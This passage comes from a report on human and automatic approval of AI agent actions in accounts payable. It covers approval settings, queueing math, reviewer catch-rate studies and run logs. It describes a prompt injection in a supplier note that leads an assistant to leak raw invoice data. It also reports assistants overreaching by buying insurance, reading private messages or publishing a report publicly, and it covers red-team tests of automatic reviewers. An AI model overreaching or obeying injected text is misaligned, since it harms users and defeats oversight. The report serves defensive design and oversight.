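| Write actions | Builder sets each tool to "Supervised" or "Autonomous" | "Always ask" by default | Approval if high-risk or irreversible |
| Limits on values | Builder chooses the records and fields a tool can change | Administrators and builders can restrict the values | Policies enforced at a gateway |
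| No answer | General approval step can approve, reject or cancel at a due date | No time limit described | Second reviewer or safe default |
| Record of the decision | General approval step stores the state, reason and comments | Not named among the logged events | Reviewer, rationale and time |

In ServiceNow, a tool in supervised mode needs human approval before it executes, according to *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. Supervised mode is still set tool by tool in the September 2026 version, according to *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, so the protection depends on whoever adds the tool. OpenAI has a safer default, described in *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, under which write actions need approval, although the builder may be able to switch an app's write actions to "Never ask" or set approval separately for specific ones.

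Limits on the values a request can contain can keep many requests out of the queue. In OpenAI's product, a builder describes a restriction in ordinary language, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one domain. The software turns this into a rule, which the builder reviews before adding it. Administrators can also set such limits for a whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). If the payment app supported it, the accounts-payable department could refuse every payment to an account that is not on file without a clerk having to review the requests. The limits apply to what the assistant asks an app to do and do not filter the data that comes back. In OpenAI's example, a rule against searching email for the word "confidential" doesn't stop another permitted search from returning an email that contains it.

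ServiceNow's tools for changing records can be similarly narrow. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, the builder sets the field values and the conditions that determine which records the tool updates. The accounts-payable assistant's separate tool for editing addresses could work this way.

Records of who approved what seem to be a weak point. OpenAI's overview of its compliance logs, as of April 2026, lists requested and completed connector calls but not approval decisions. An auditor might see that the assistant changed an account but not who allowed it, so a company should approve a test request and look for the reviewer's name in the exported log. Kodathala and colleagues found no agent kit that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with AI coding agents, found that only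 20 per cent logged or audited the agents' actions.

### Who may approve a request

In many products, the person who asks the assistant to do something also approves the action. Chen describes supervised mode as a choice about whether to ask the user for permission, and a ServiceNow agent runs by default with the identity of whoever invoked it. Approval by the requester can catch the assistant's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, who could tell the assistant to change a supplier's account and then approve the change.

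Accountants use separation of duties, which means that no single person can carry out a sensitive transaction from start to finish. To apply this rule, an approval queue has to exclude some reviewers for each request. An employee who started a run should not approve its changes to bank accounts, and the clerk who approves the packaging supplier's new account should not also release the first payment to it. If a clerk corrects the account number in a request and then approves it, only one person has looked at the new number, so an edited bank account should go to a second clerk.

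ServiceNow's general approval step can require approval from a set number or percentage of people, or from everyone on a list. A second approver is worth the delay for large payments and changes to bank accounts. Requiring one for every request would double the number of decisions, and approvers might not keep up.

### How long requests wait

Suppose two clerks share one queue, each decision takes four minutes on average, and 20 requests arrive per hour. Each clerk can decide 15 requests an hour, so together they can handle 30 and are busy two-thirds of the time. Some requests still wait, because they arrive at irregular intervals, sometimes when both clerks are busy.

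The standard model for this situation is called M/M/2. Each M stands for "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last request doesn't help predict when the next will arrive, and the time a clerk has already spent on a decision doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The 2 is the number of clerks. If λ requests arrive per hour and one clerk can decide μ per hour, the share of time that the clerks are busy is ρ = λ/(2μ).

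Let pₙ be the share of time that n requests are in the system, either waiting or with a clerk. In the long run, the system goes from n requests to n + 1 as often as it goes back. With one request present, only one clerk is working, so λp₀ = μp₁, which gives p₁ = 2ρp₀. With two or more, both clerks are working, so λpₙ = 2μpₙ₊₁ and each further share is ρ times the one before. Therefore pₙ = 2ρⁿp₀ for every n from 1 upwards. The shares add up to 1, so p₀ = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

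When n is greater than 2, n − 2 requests are waiting. Averaging this over all values of n gives a mean number waiting of L = 2ρ³/(1 − ρ²). By Little's law, the mean number waiting equals the arrival rate times the mean wait, so dividing L by λ gives the mean wait W. With S = 1/μ for the mean decision time, the result is:

W = S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

At 20 requests an hour, ρ is 2/3 and the mean wait is 4 × (4/9)/(5/9) = 3.2 minutes. At 28 an hour, ρ is 14/15 and the mean wait is 4 × 196/29, or about 27 minutes.

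| Requests per hour | Share of time clerks are busy | Mean wait | Mean number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 3.2 minutes | 1.1 |
| 24 | 80% | 7.1 minutes | 2.8 |
| 28 | 93% | 27 minutes | 12.6 |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If requests rise from 20 to 28 an hour, or from 160 to 224 over an eight-hour day, the average wait becomes more than eight times as long. An administrator who adds one more approval rule could easily cause this without noticing. At 28 requests an hour, a third clerk would cut the wait to about 1.4 minutes. Shortening each decision by a minute, to three minutes, would cut the wait to 2.9 minutes, but clerks might then miss fraud they would have caught with the extra time.

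The queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that most decisions are quick while a few take much longer. It also assumes two equally fast clerks who have no other work, take requests in order of arrival and never let one expire. An accounts-payable department breaks several of these assumptions, because invoices bunch at the end of the month, clerks go to lunch, and one run can produce many requests at once. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on pending requests within a run in any of the seven agent kits where they could test this, and in five of them the language model raised 20 requests in a single turn. Two clerks need 40 minutes to clear 20 requests, so a cap on pending requests per run is sensible.

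The figures are also long-run averages. At 28 requests an hour, the queue takes longer than a working day to settle at its average, so waits are shorter on a day that starts with an empty queue and longer on one that starts with a backlog. The formula is more useful for deciding how many clerks to assign than for promising suppliers an answer within 27 minutes. AWS recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests. If that number stays above three for most of the day, these clerks are probably busy more than 80 per cent of the time, and a small increase in requests will make the wait much longer.

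### Deciding requests in batches

A clerk can review requests in batches instead of answering each one as it arrives. If someone opens the queue every four hours, a request waits two hours on average, which is acceptable for an invoice due in 30 days. One phone call can then settle several requests from the same supplier. The clerk can also spot patterns across requests, such as three unrelated suppliers asking to move to the same new account, which is alarming even though each request may look ordinary alone.

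The danger in batch approval is a button that approves everything on the screen. The software should store a separate decision for each action and let the clerk remove individual requests from the batch. It should also freeze the list when the clerk opens it, because a request that arrives while the clerk is reading could otherwise be approved with the others. Even with these safeguards, changes to bank accounts are a poor fit for batch approval, since each needs its own confirmation from the supplier.

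### Approvals granted in advance

The surest way to shorten the queue is to approve some actions in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how well current systems support this. The researchers surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set permissions for AI agents, and in May and June 2026 they tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex.

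The proposals had three main goals. Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low, eleven expressed permissions with formal precision, and twelve enforced them predictably, using ordinary code or asking the user instead of letting an AI model decide. None did all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that the user could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. When Michael and Roesner set an action to "Needs approval" in Claude, the software still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred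 permission from the user's prompt. A draft does little harm, but a company that relies on such a setting for payments should test it first. The five agents are general-purpose assistants, and OpenAI's workspace agents are already more flexible than ChatGPT's chat mode was, since builders can exempt particular write actions from approval.

People who can set approval rules in advance often choose to be asked each time instead. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9 a day, but the total time people spent was not reliably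 lower once Yan included setting the rules.

Yan acknowledges that the four broad categories may have been the problem. Few people would want to allow or forbid all spending. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

For the accounts-payable assistant, the head of accounts payable might approve in advance all payments of up to €2,000 that match a purchase order and go to an account that has not changed for 90 days. The rule should also cap the daily total for each supplier, so that one large payment cannot go through as several small ones. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, an advance approval covers only actions that match every value the user approved, except for values the user explicitly left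 open within a limit. Each advance approval also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

Somebody must also be able to withdraw an advance approval. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork could not revoke access they had granted to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. A paused accounts-payable run could cause the same problem if it resumed under a rule the company had since withdrawn. The software should therefore check the current rules immediately before it executes a payment, and return the payment to the queue if the advance approval no longer applies.

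## How well reviewers catch harmful requests

To measure how well reviewers catch harmful requests, somebody has to plant harmful requests among harmless ones and count how many the reviewers approve. Researchers did this in three studies in 2026. The overall approval rate is a poor measure because most requests are harmless. If 995 of 1,000 are, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of them, and someone who clicks without reading approves 100 per cent. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve, and the catch rate is the share they stop. Both should be read alongside the share of legitimate requests that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything stops every harmful request but also blocks all legitimate work.

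### Four versions of an approval screen

Suppose a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the assistant copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who doesn't know where the file's contents came from can't see that the request breaks the user's restriction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative failure. It differs from a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

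Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, took part in a test of which screens help with such cases. Each was assigned to one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person reviewed 12 requests, six harmless and six harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from email and calendar work, shared documents and procurement.

The plain prompt showed a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact values of the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the effect of the action. Directly above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this was allowed, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with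 the instruction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The added benefit of moving from the log to the statement is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true difference lies in that range. The range includes zero, so the statement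 may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. However, people decided about five seconds faster with the statement, so it is still the better choice.

The statement did not help with every kind of harmful request. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. A single sentence may leave out too much when data has passed through several files, so the researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

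Better screens also made people more suspicious of legitimate requests. Moving from the plain prompt to the statement prevented unsafe approvals for 37 of 120 harmful requests but added wrong rejections for 7 of 120 legitimate ones. That is a good trade when half of all requests are harmful, as in this study. If only 50 requests in 10,000 were harmful and the same rates held, the statement would stop about 15 more harmful requests and reject about 580 more legitimate ones. The rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see a harmful request are likely to approve more of everything.

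### Designing the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles: restate what the user asked for, word for word; show the exact action that will run; state its combined consequence; and link every claim to evidence the reviewer can open. Applied to the packaging supplier that wants to change banks, they might produce this request:

| Part of the screen | What the clerk sees |
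|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Change bank details only after phoning the supplier on the number on file" |
| Exact action | Replace the account ending 4471 with the account ending 9026 |
| Consequence | Three open invoices, $18,400 in total, will go to an account that first appeared in an email this morning |
| Evidence | The email; the supplier record; the three invoices. No phone call on record |

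A plain prompt for the same action might read "Update supplier record". The last line of the table matters as much as the others, because the fourth principle also requires the screen to show gaps in the evidence. Without that line, a clerk could assume that a colleague had already made the call.

The statement of consequences also creates a risk, because reviewers may come to rely on it. If the software traces a file to the wrong source, a clear, confidently worded statement could mislead reviewers who would have spotted the problem in the log. Nobody has yet tested this with deliberately wrong statements, and Hossain and colleagues call such a study a necessary next step.

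The assistant's own explanation deserves even more caution. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the specialists were not looking for fraud. But if experts adopt an agent's view this readily, a clerk who reads "the supplier has confirmed its new account" before looking at the email may do the same. It seems sensible to put the explanation below the evidence.

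### Why standing rules protected least

Yan's experiment included 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven overreached by doing things the user hadn't asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or rejected every action. A second group of 44 had an automatic reviewer, which let eight actions through and left the other ten for the participants to review. A third group of 35 had set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

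People who decided every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with 53.9 per cent for the group with the automatic reviewer and 39.6 per cent for the group with rules. After adjustment, the rules group was 20.1 percentage points below the people who decided every action and 14.5 points below the group with the automatic reviewer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

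The 35 people in that group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 came up as prompts, because most people had chosen "ask", and people approved 133 of them. Most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead therefore did so because people approved them, not because of the rules.

The group with rules also approved overreach in 66.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group without rules. This difference accounts for the whole shortfall. At the lower rate, they would have approved about 80 of the 199 prompts. Including the 15 automatic approvals, 39 per cent of all overreach would then have been approved, about the same as without rules.

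Yan notes that the study cannot identify why they approved so readily. Selection may be part of the reason, since people who chose "never" saw no prompts, which left the more permissive ones to answer. But selection cannot explain the whole gap. When the assistant wanted to post publicly that the user was travelling, 31 of the 35 people with rules got a prompt and 15 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would be 43 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in the group that decided every action. People who have set rules may feel that they have already done the careful part. They rated their control over the assistant about as highly as the other groups did, so reviewers' confidence is not evidence that a company is protected.

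The automatic reviewer escalated all seven overreach actions, but people approved them 46 per cent of the time. The prompts these people saw described each action in the same neutral words that other participants saw, and didn't explain why it had been escalated. An automatic reviewer that only passes requests on therefore protects no better than the person who answers them, and it should at least tell that person what looked wrong.

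Some of the overreach was also mild. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68 per cent of the overreach. A smaller doubt about the design is that Yan recruited more than half of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the people recruited at first.

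### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with a much lower catch rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study using Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before running commands on the computer. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

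Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the harmful command. An automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected.

These figures offer little evidence that people and software miss different things, or that using both would catch nearly everything. The automatic reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a hurried human check to the automatic review would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

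About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who clicked fastest may also have reached 50 prompts soonest, so fatigue may explain only part of the difference.

Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer and published the study to justify making it the default. The experiment is still informative because the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment included only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the automatic reviewer blocks harmless ones.

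### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts gradually stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rates alone do not prove carelessness. Users are more likely to reject whole plans, turning down 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach, so the figure does not measure how often users catch harmful requests, but it suggests that they pay attention to a request that contains a real decision.

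In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their carelessness. Most (76.6 per cent) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A queue full of harmless read requests therefore wastes attention that people would more willingly give to requests for changes.

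Records of actual work show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code contributions from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, they approved code more often and scrutinized it less. The agents may have improved over that time, or reviewers may have learned which ones to trust, and either would justify some of the extra approvals.

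Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43 per cent of active users had written rules so broad that they allowed almost any command. In accounts payable, a clerk can't switch off the queue, but can approve everything in it. If two clerks share 160 requests a day, each will have reviewed more than 50 well before the end of the day. Clerks who spend four minutes on a request probably tire differently from programmers who click every few seconds, and nobody has measured how the share of harmful requests they catch changes over a shift.

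### Why the catch rates differ so much

The three studies produced catch rates from 13.6 to 75.8 per cent for people who decided each request themselves.

| | Hossain and colleagues | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen | 59.6% | 13.6% |
| Harmful requests | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| Screen | From a short description to a statement of consequences | Plain description with data, recipient or amount | Text of a command |
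| Main task | Deciding requests | Supervising an assistant | Coding |
| Participants | Unpaid volunteers | People outside the software industry, paid $10 | Paid professional testers |

Harmful requests were common in the first two studies, and after seeing two or three, a participant knows to look for more. Anthropic's testers saw only routine prompts before the dangerous one. An accounts-payable clerk also sees mostly routine requests. If 0.5 per cent of requests are harmful and each clerk decides 80 a day, a clerk sees a harmful one every two or three days.

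Reviewers also needed different skills for different screens. Yan's participants saw the assistant's request to buy a $25 lounge pass, which anyone can judge. Recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge. A request to change a bank account is easy to understand but hard to judge from the screen alone.

Participants in the first study did nothing but approve or reject requests, and those in the second did little else. Each prompt interrupted the coding testers while they were trying to finish something else. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it is a reason to use a dedicated reviewer rather than an employee who approves requests between other tasks.

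Motivation in these studies is harder to compare with motivation at work. Nobody could lose anything by approving a harmful request, because Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code and Yan's participants weren't spending their own money. A clerk who will have to explain a lost payment has a stronger reason to check carefully. But the sessions in the first two studies took about 20 and 11 minutes, and it is easier to stay alert for that long than for a working day.

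Because all these conditions changed at once, the studies cannot show how much each one matters. The figure of 13.6 per cent shows how much people can miss when they click through prompts about coding commands during other work, but it does not tell us the catch rate of an accounts-payable department reviewing invoices. A company would have to test its own clerks to find their rate.

### The case for automatic reviewers

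In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer's catch rate did not change with the length of the session. Automatic review also costs little, while people have limited time to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

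Anthropic also examined real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. Another model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people did in each. In one case inside the company, which could easily happen in a finance department, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic reviewer stopped it.

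Outside firms also tested the automatic reviewer. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, planted attacks in records of coding work. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements based on Apollo's findings. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running with the reviewer, and none succeeded. That second result is mostly due to the models themselves, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even without permission checks.

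Ordinary software can also take over part of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. In 120 runs under attack, it cut completed harmful actions from 52 to 6 with one AI model and from 58 to 7 with another. The number of harmless tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120. But the program needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain action, only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks finished. The researchers suggest sending uncertain actions to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

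That program worked because it compared each action with the user's own restriction. Without the comparison, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86.2 to 37.5 per cent. An automatic reviewer that checks only for general dangers might likewise approve a payment that breaks a company's purchasing rules.

### The case for keeping people

The information needed to judge a request is often outside the software. An automatic reviewer can detect that a bank account is new and that the email came from an unfamiliar address, but it cannot confirm that a supplier changed banks unless someone has phoned the supplier and recorded the answer. A clerk may also know that the supplier's finance director has just left, or that its invoices never arrive on a Sunday.

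An automatic reviewer's errors can also spread further than a person's. A tired clerk who misses a forged email loses the company one payment. If an automatic reviewer can't detect some kind of forgery, it may approve every example, and a fraudster who finds one that works can reuse it on other companies with the same product. Daily limits on payments to new accounts restrict the losses in both cases.

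Anthropic notes that automatic review does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. In accounts payable, the closest equivalents are changes to bank details and large first payments. A company should keep human approval for these requests, however well an automatic reviewer performs on the rest.

Keeping it may require someone to check the settings, because automatic review is becoming the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic review as a research preview on 24 March, and it became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers had to opt in. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions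 in the terminal and the VS Code editor in version 2.1.283 and later, regardless of plan. A blog post by timwei, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026), dates this change to 25 September.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in their organisations. An Enterprise company may therefore already have automatic review in Claude Code but still have manual approval in other Claude apps.

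Administrators can set a different default for Claude Code, turn automatic review off, or keep it and exempt particular tools. According to Anthropic, no mode automatically approves connector tools that an organisation has set to "ask", provided the setting reaches the session. If the accounts-payable assistant ran on such a product, setting the tool for changing bank accounts to "ask" would preserve human approval where it matters most.

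### What a review is worth

Reviewing a request is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c the catch rate, L the loss if a harmful request goes through, and k the cost of one review. The average net value of a review is:

V = p × c × L − k

Suppose 0.5 per cent of requests are harmful and each harmful request would cost the company $2,000. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per request. If a clerk costs $60 an hour and takes four minutes to review a request, each review costs $4.

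| Catch rate | Where people achieved it | Loss averted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Coding testers | $1.36 | −$2.64 |
| 45.0% | Plain prompt | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| 75.8% | Statement of consequences | $7.58 | $3.58 |

With these assumptions, a review pays for itself once the catch rate exceeds 40 per cent. The clerk's wages are the same in every row, so investing in a better screen could make a loss-making review save money.

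Wrong rejections reduce the benefit. With the plain prompt, people rejected 8.3 per cent of legitimate requests. If each wrong rejection costs $10 in phone calls and late payment, the average cost is 83 cents per request, and each review loses 33 cents overall. With the statement of consequences, wrong rejections cost $1.41 per request, and each review has a net value of $2.17.

The result also depends heavily on the $4 cost of a review. Participants who saw the statement took a median of 33 seconds, which costs 55 cents at the same wage. At that price, review would pay for itself even with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. But a clerk can't phone a supplier in 33 seconds, and clerks need that call to catch a fraudulent change of bank account.

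Whether a $4 review is worthwhile depends on the request, which averages obscure. For a change of bank account, the probability of fraud might be 2 per cent and the loss $20,000, so the expected loss is $400. Even a poor reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of frauds reduces that by $54. For a routine payment that matches its order and goes to an account the company has paid for years, the probability might be 0.01 per cent and the loss $2,000. The expected loss is then 20 cents, so even catching every fraud wouldn't justify the review, and the company should approve such payments in advance.

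If an automatic reviewer screened invoices before the clerk and caught 89 per cent of the harmful ones, as it did with commands, the expected loss would fall from $10 to $1.10 per request. At $4 per review, having even a perfect clerk check everything it let through would then cost more than it saved. The clerk's time is better spent on the requests it stopped and on the few kinds, such as new bank accounts, where a single miss is expensive. A company that could not survive one very large fraudulent payment should review very large payments even if those reviews cost more than they save on average, because the formula gives the same weight to one loss of $2 million as to a thousand losses of $2,000.

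## Run logs and how people read them

If the accounts-payable department approves routine payments in advance, no clerk sees them before they go out, so staff have to check the run log to find out what the assistant did. They also need the log for actions a clerk reviewed, because only the record of the call shows what the software did after the approval.

### The log of one invoice run

The log below is for the packaging supplier's invoice, assuming the supplier really has changed banks. Every event includes the run's identifier, R-20418, so one search finds them all. The log records the email that triggered the run, since no employee or schedule started it.

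| Event | Parent | Time | What happened | Result | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:41:02 | Run begins, triggered by email M-5521 | AP assistant, version 14 | |
| 2 | 1 | 09:41:02 | Model call | Tool call: read invoice | 0.4¢ |
| 3 | 1 | 09:41:05 | Read invoice (M-5521) | Supplier 2210; $6,200; order 7718; account ending 9026 | |
| 4 | 1 | 09:41:06 | Model call | Tool call: read purchase order | 0.6¢ |
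| 5 | 1 | 09:41:09 | Read purchase order (7718) | $6,200; account on file ends 4471 | |
| 6 | 1 | 09:41:10 | Model call | Tool call: change bank account | 0.7¢ |
| 7 | 1 | 09:41:14 | Change bank account (supplier 2210, from 4471 to 9026) | Held for approval; done at 10:05:41 | |
| 8 | 7 | 10:05:40 | Decision by D. Moreau, payables clerk | Approved: "confirmed by phone" | |
| 9 | 1 | 10:05:42 | Model call | Tool call: prepare payment | 0.8¢ |
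| 10 | 1 | 10:05:45 | Prepare payment ($6,200 to account ending 9026) | Payment P-3307 prepared, not released | |
| 11 | 1 | 10:05:46 | Model call | Summary of the run | 0.5¢ |

The run took almost 25 minutes, but the assistant worked for only about 20 seconds and spent the rest waiting for the clerk. The five model calls cost 3 cents, or $30 a day if all 1,000 invoices were like this one. The $4 cost of the clerk's review doesn't appear in the log.

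An investigator needs the arguments as well as the tool names. If event 7 contained only "change bank account" and "success", it wouldn't show which account the money would go to. The clerk's comment is weaker evidence than the rest. The software recorded that Moreau typed "confirmed by phone", but an auditor has to check the phone records to know whether the call took place.

### From events to a trace

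Each event in the table has a parent, the larger piece of work it belongs to. Most belong directly to the run, while the clerk's decision belongs to the change of bank account. In engineering terms, a span is a piece of work with a start and an end, and a trace is a set of spans linked in this way. Software usually displays a trace as an indented list or as bars on a timeline.

Links between log entries and their parents matter when several things happen at once. One run can raise 20 approval requests in a single turn, and a flat list sorted by time might show a clerk's 20 decisions in a different order from the requests. The links also let staff search for every change of bank account that has no approval beneath it. The search should return nothing, and any result means that either the approval rule or the log is broken.

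A trace can also extend beyond the assistant's software. If the accounting system records its work under the same trace identifier, its spans, such as the one for updating the supplier record, appear beneath the change of bank account. If the assistant hands a task to a second assistant, the second run can be recorded under the first. An investigator who starts from a suspicious payment can follow the parent spans up to the email that triggered the first run.

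### A standard that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and traces, so that one dashboard can display records from many vendors' software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the operations in an assistant's trace. The whole run is "invoke_agent", each model call is "chat", and each tool call is "execute_tool". The conventions also name the fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, errors, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and wrote. Software can calculate the cost of a call from the token counts and the provider's prices.

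The log has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. A request for a general model name may go to a dated version of that model, so the second field can help explain why an assistant starts behaving differently when nobody in the company has changed anything.

The conventions make the chat history optional, and it is off by default. Leaving it out keeps confidential text out of the logs but also removes evidence of prompt injection. For example, the trace of a manipulated run might show that the assistant read an email and then changed an account, but not the sentence in the email that caused the change. If an assistant reads documents from strangers, the company should either record the text or keep the originals under the identifiers used in the log.

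The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI were still unfinished in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June and still marked them as "Development", with no official release by 21 August. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version. Greptime also reports that `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` as the field for the model's provider. Later versions added conventions for the Model Context Protocol and changed how software names tool calls.

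Such changes can make a dashboard wrong without producing an error. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep its old field names unless an administrator opts in to the new ones, so two assistants in one company may store the provider under different names. A chart built on the new name would leave out the assistant that uses the old one, and a reader could think that assistant was inactive. Vendors also add their own fields. Manus, which sells a general-purpose AI agent, uses the conventions' name for a tool but its own fields for the connector behind it. A company that collects logs from several products therefore needs someone to translate the fields into one set of names and check the translation after each update.

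### Three records of the same work

The run log, the administrative audit log and the assistant's summary are easy to confuse, because a dashboard may show all three under "activity".

| Record | Who or what writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | The software around the model | At 10:05:41 the assistant changed supplier 2210's account |
| Administrative audit log | The software that manages users and settings | On 2 November an administrator gave the assistant the tool for changing accounts |
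| Summary | The model | "Invoice matched and payment prepared" |

An investigation often needs the first two together, since the run log shows the change of account and the administrative log shows who made it possible. (The registry's configuration history may hold the same information for the assistant's own settings.)

Products divide log records differently. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, collects eight types of log from OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT. The audit log covers administrative actions such as role changes and workspace policies. A separate log covers workspace agents, including their runs and changes to the agents themselves. When somebody publishes a new version of an agent, the entry in this log can include the agent's instructions, model, approval policy and the tools allowed for each connector. Someone who looks for that change only in the audit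 log might conclude that it never happened.

An agent log contains both records of tool calls and messages the agent wrote, so an auditor who searches it for "payment prepared" may find a mix of the two. Filtering by event type separates them.

### Why a summary cannot replace the log

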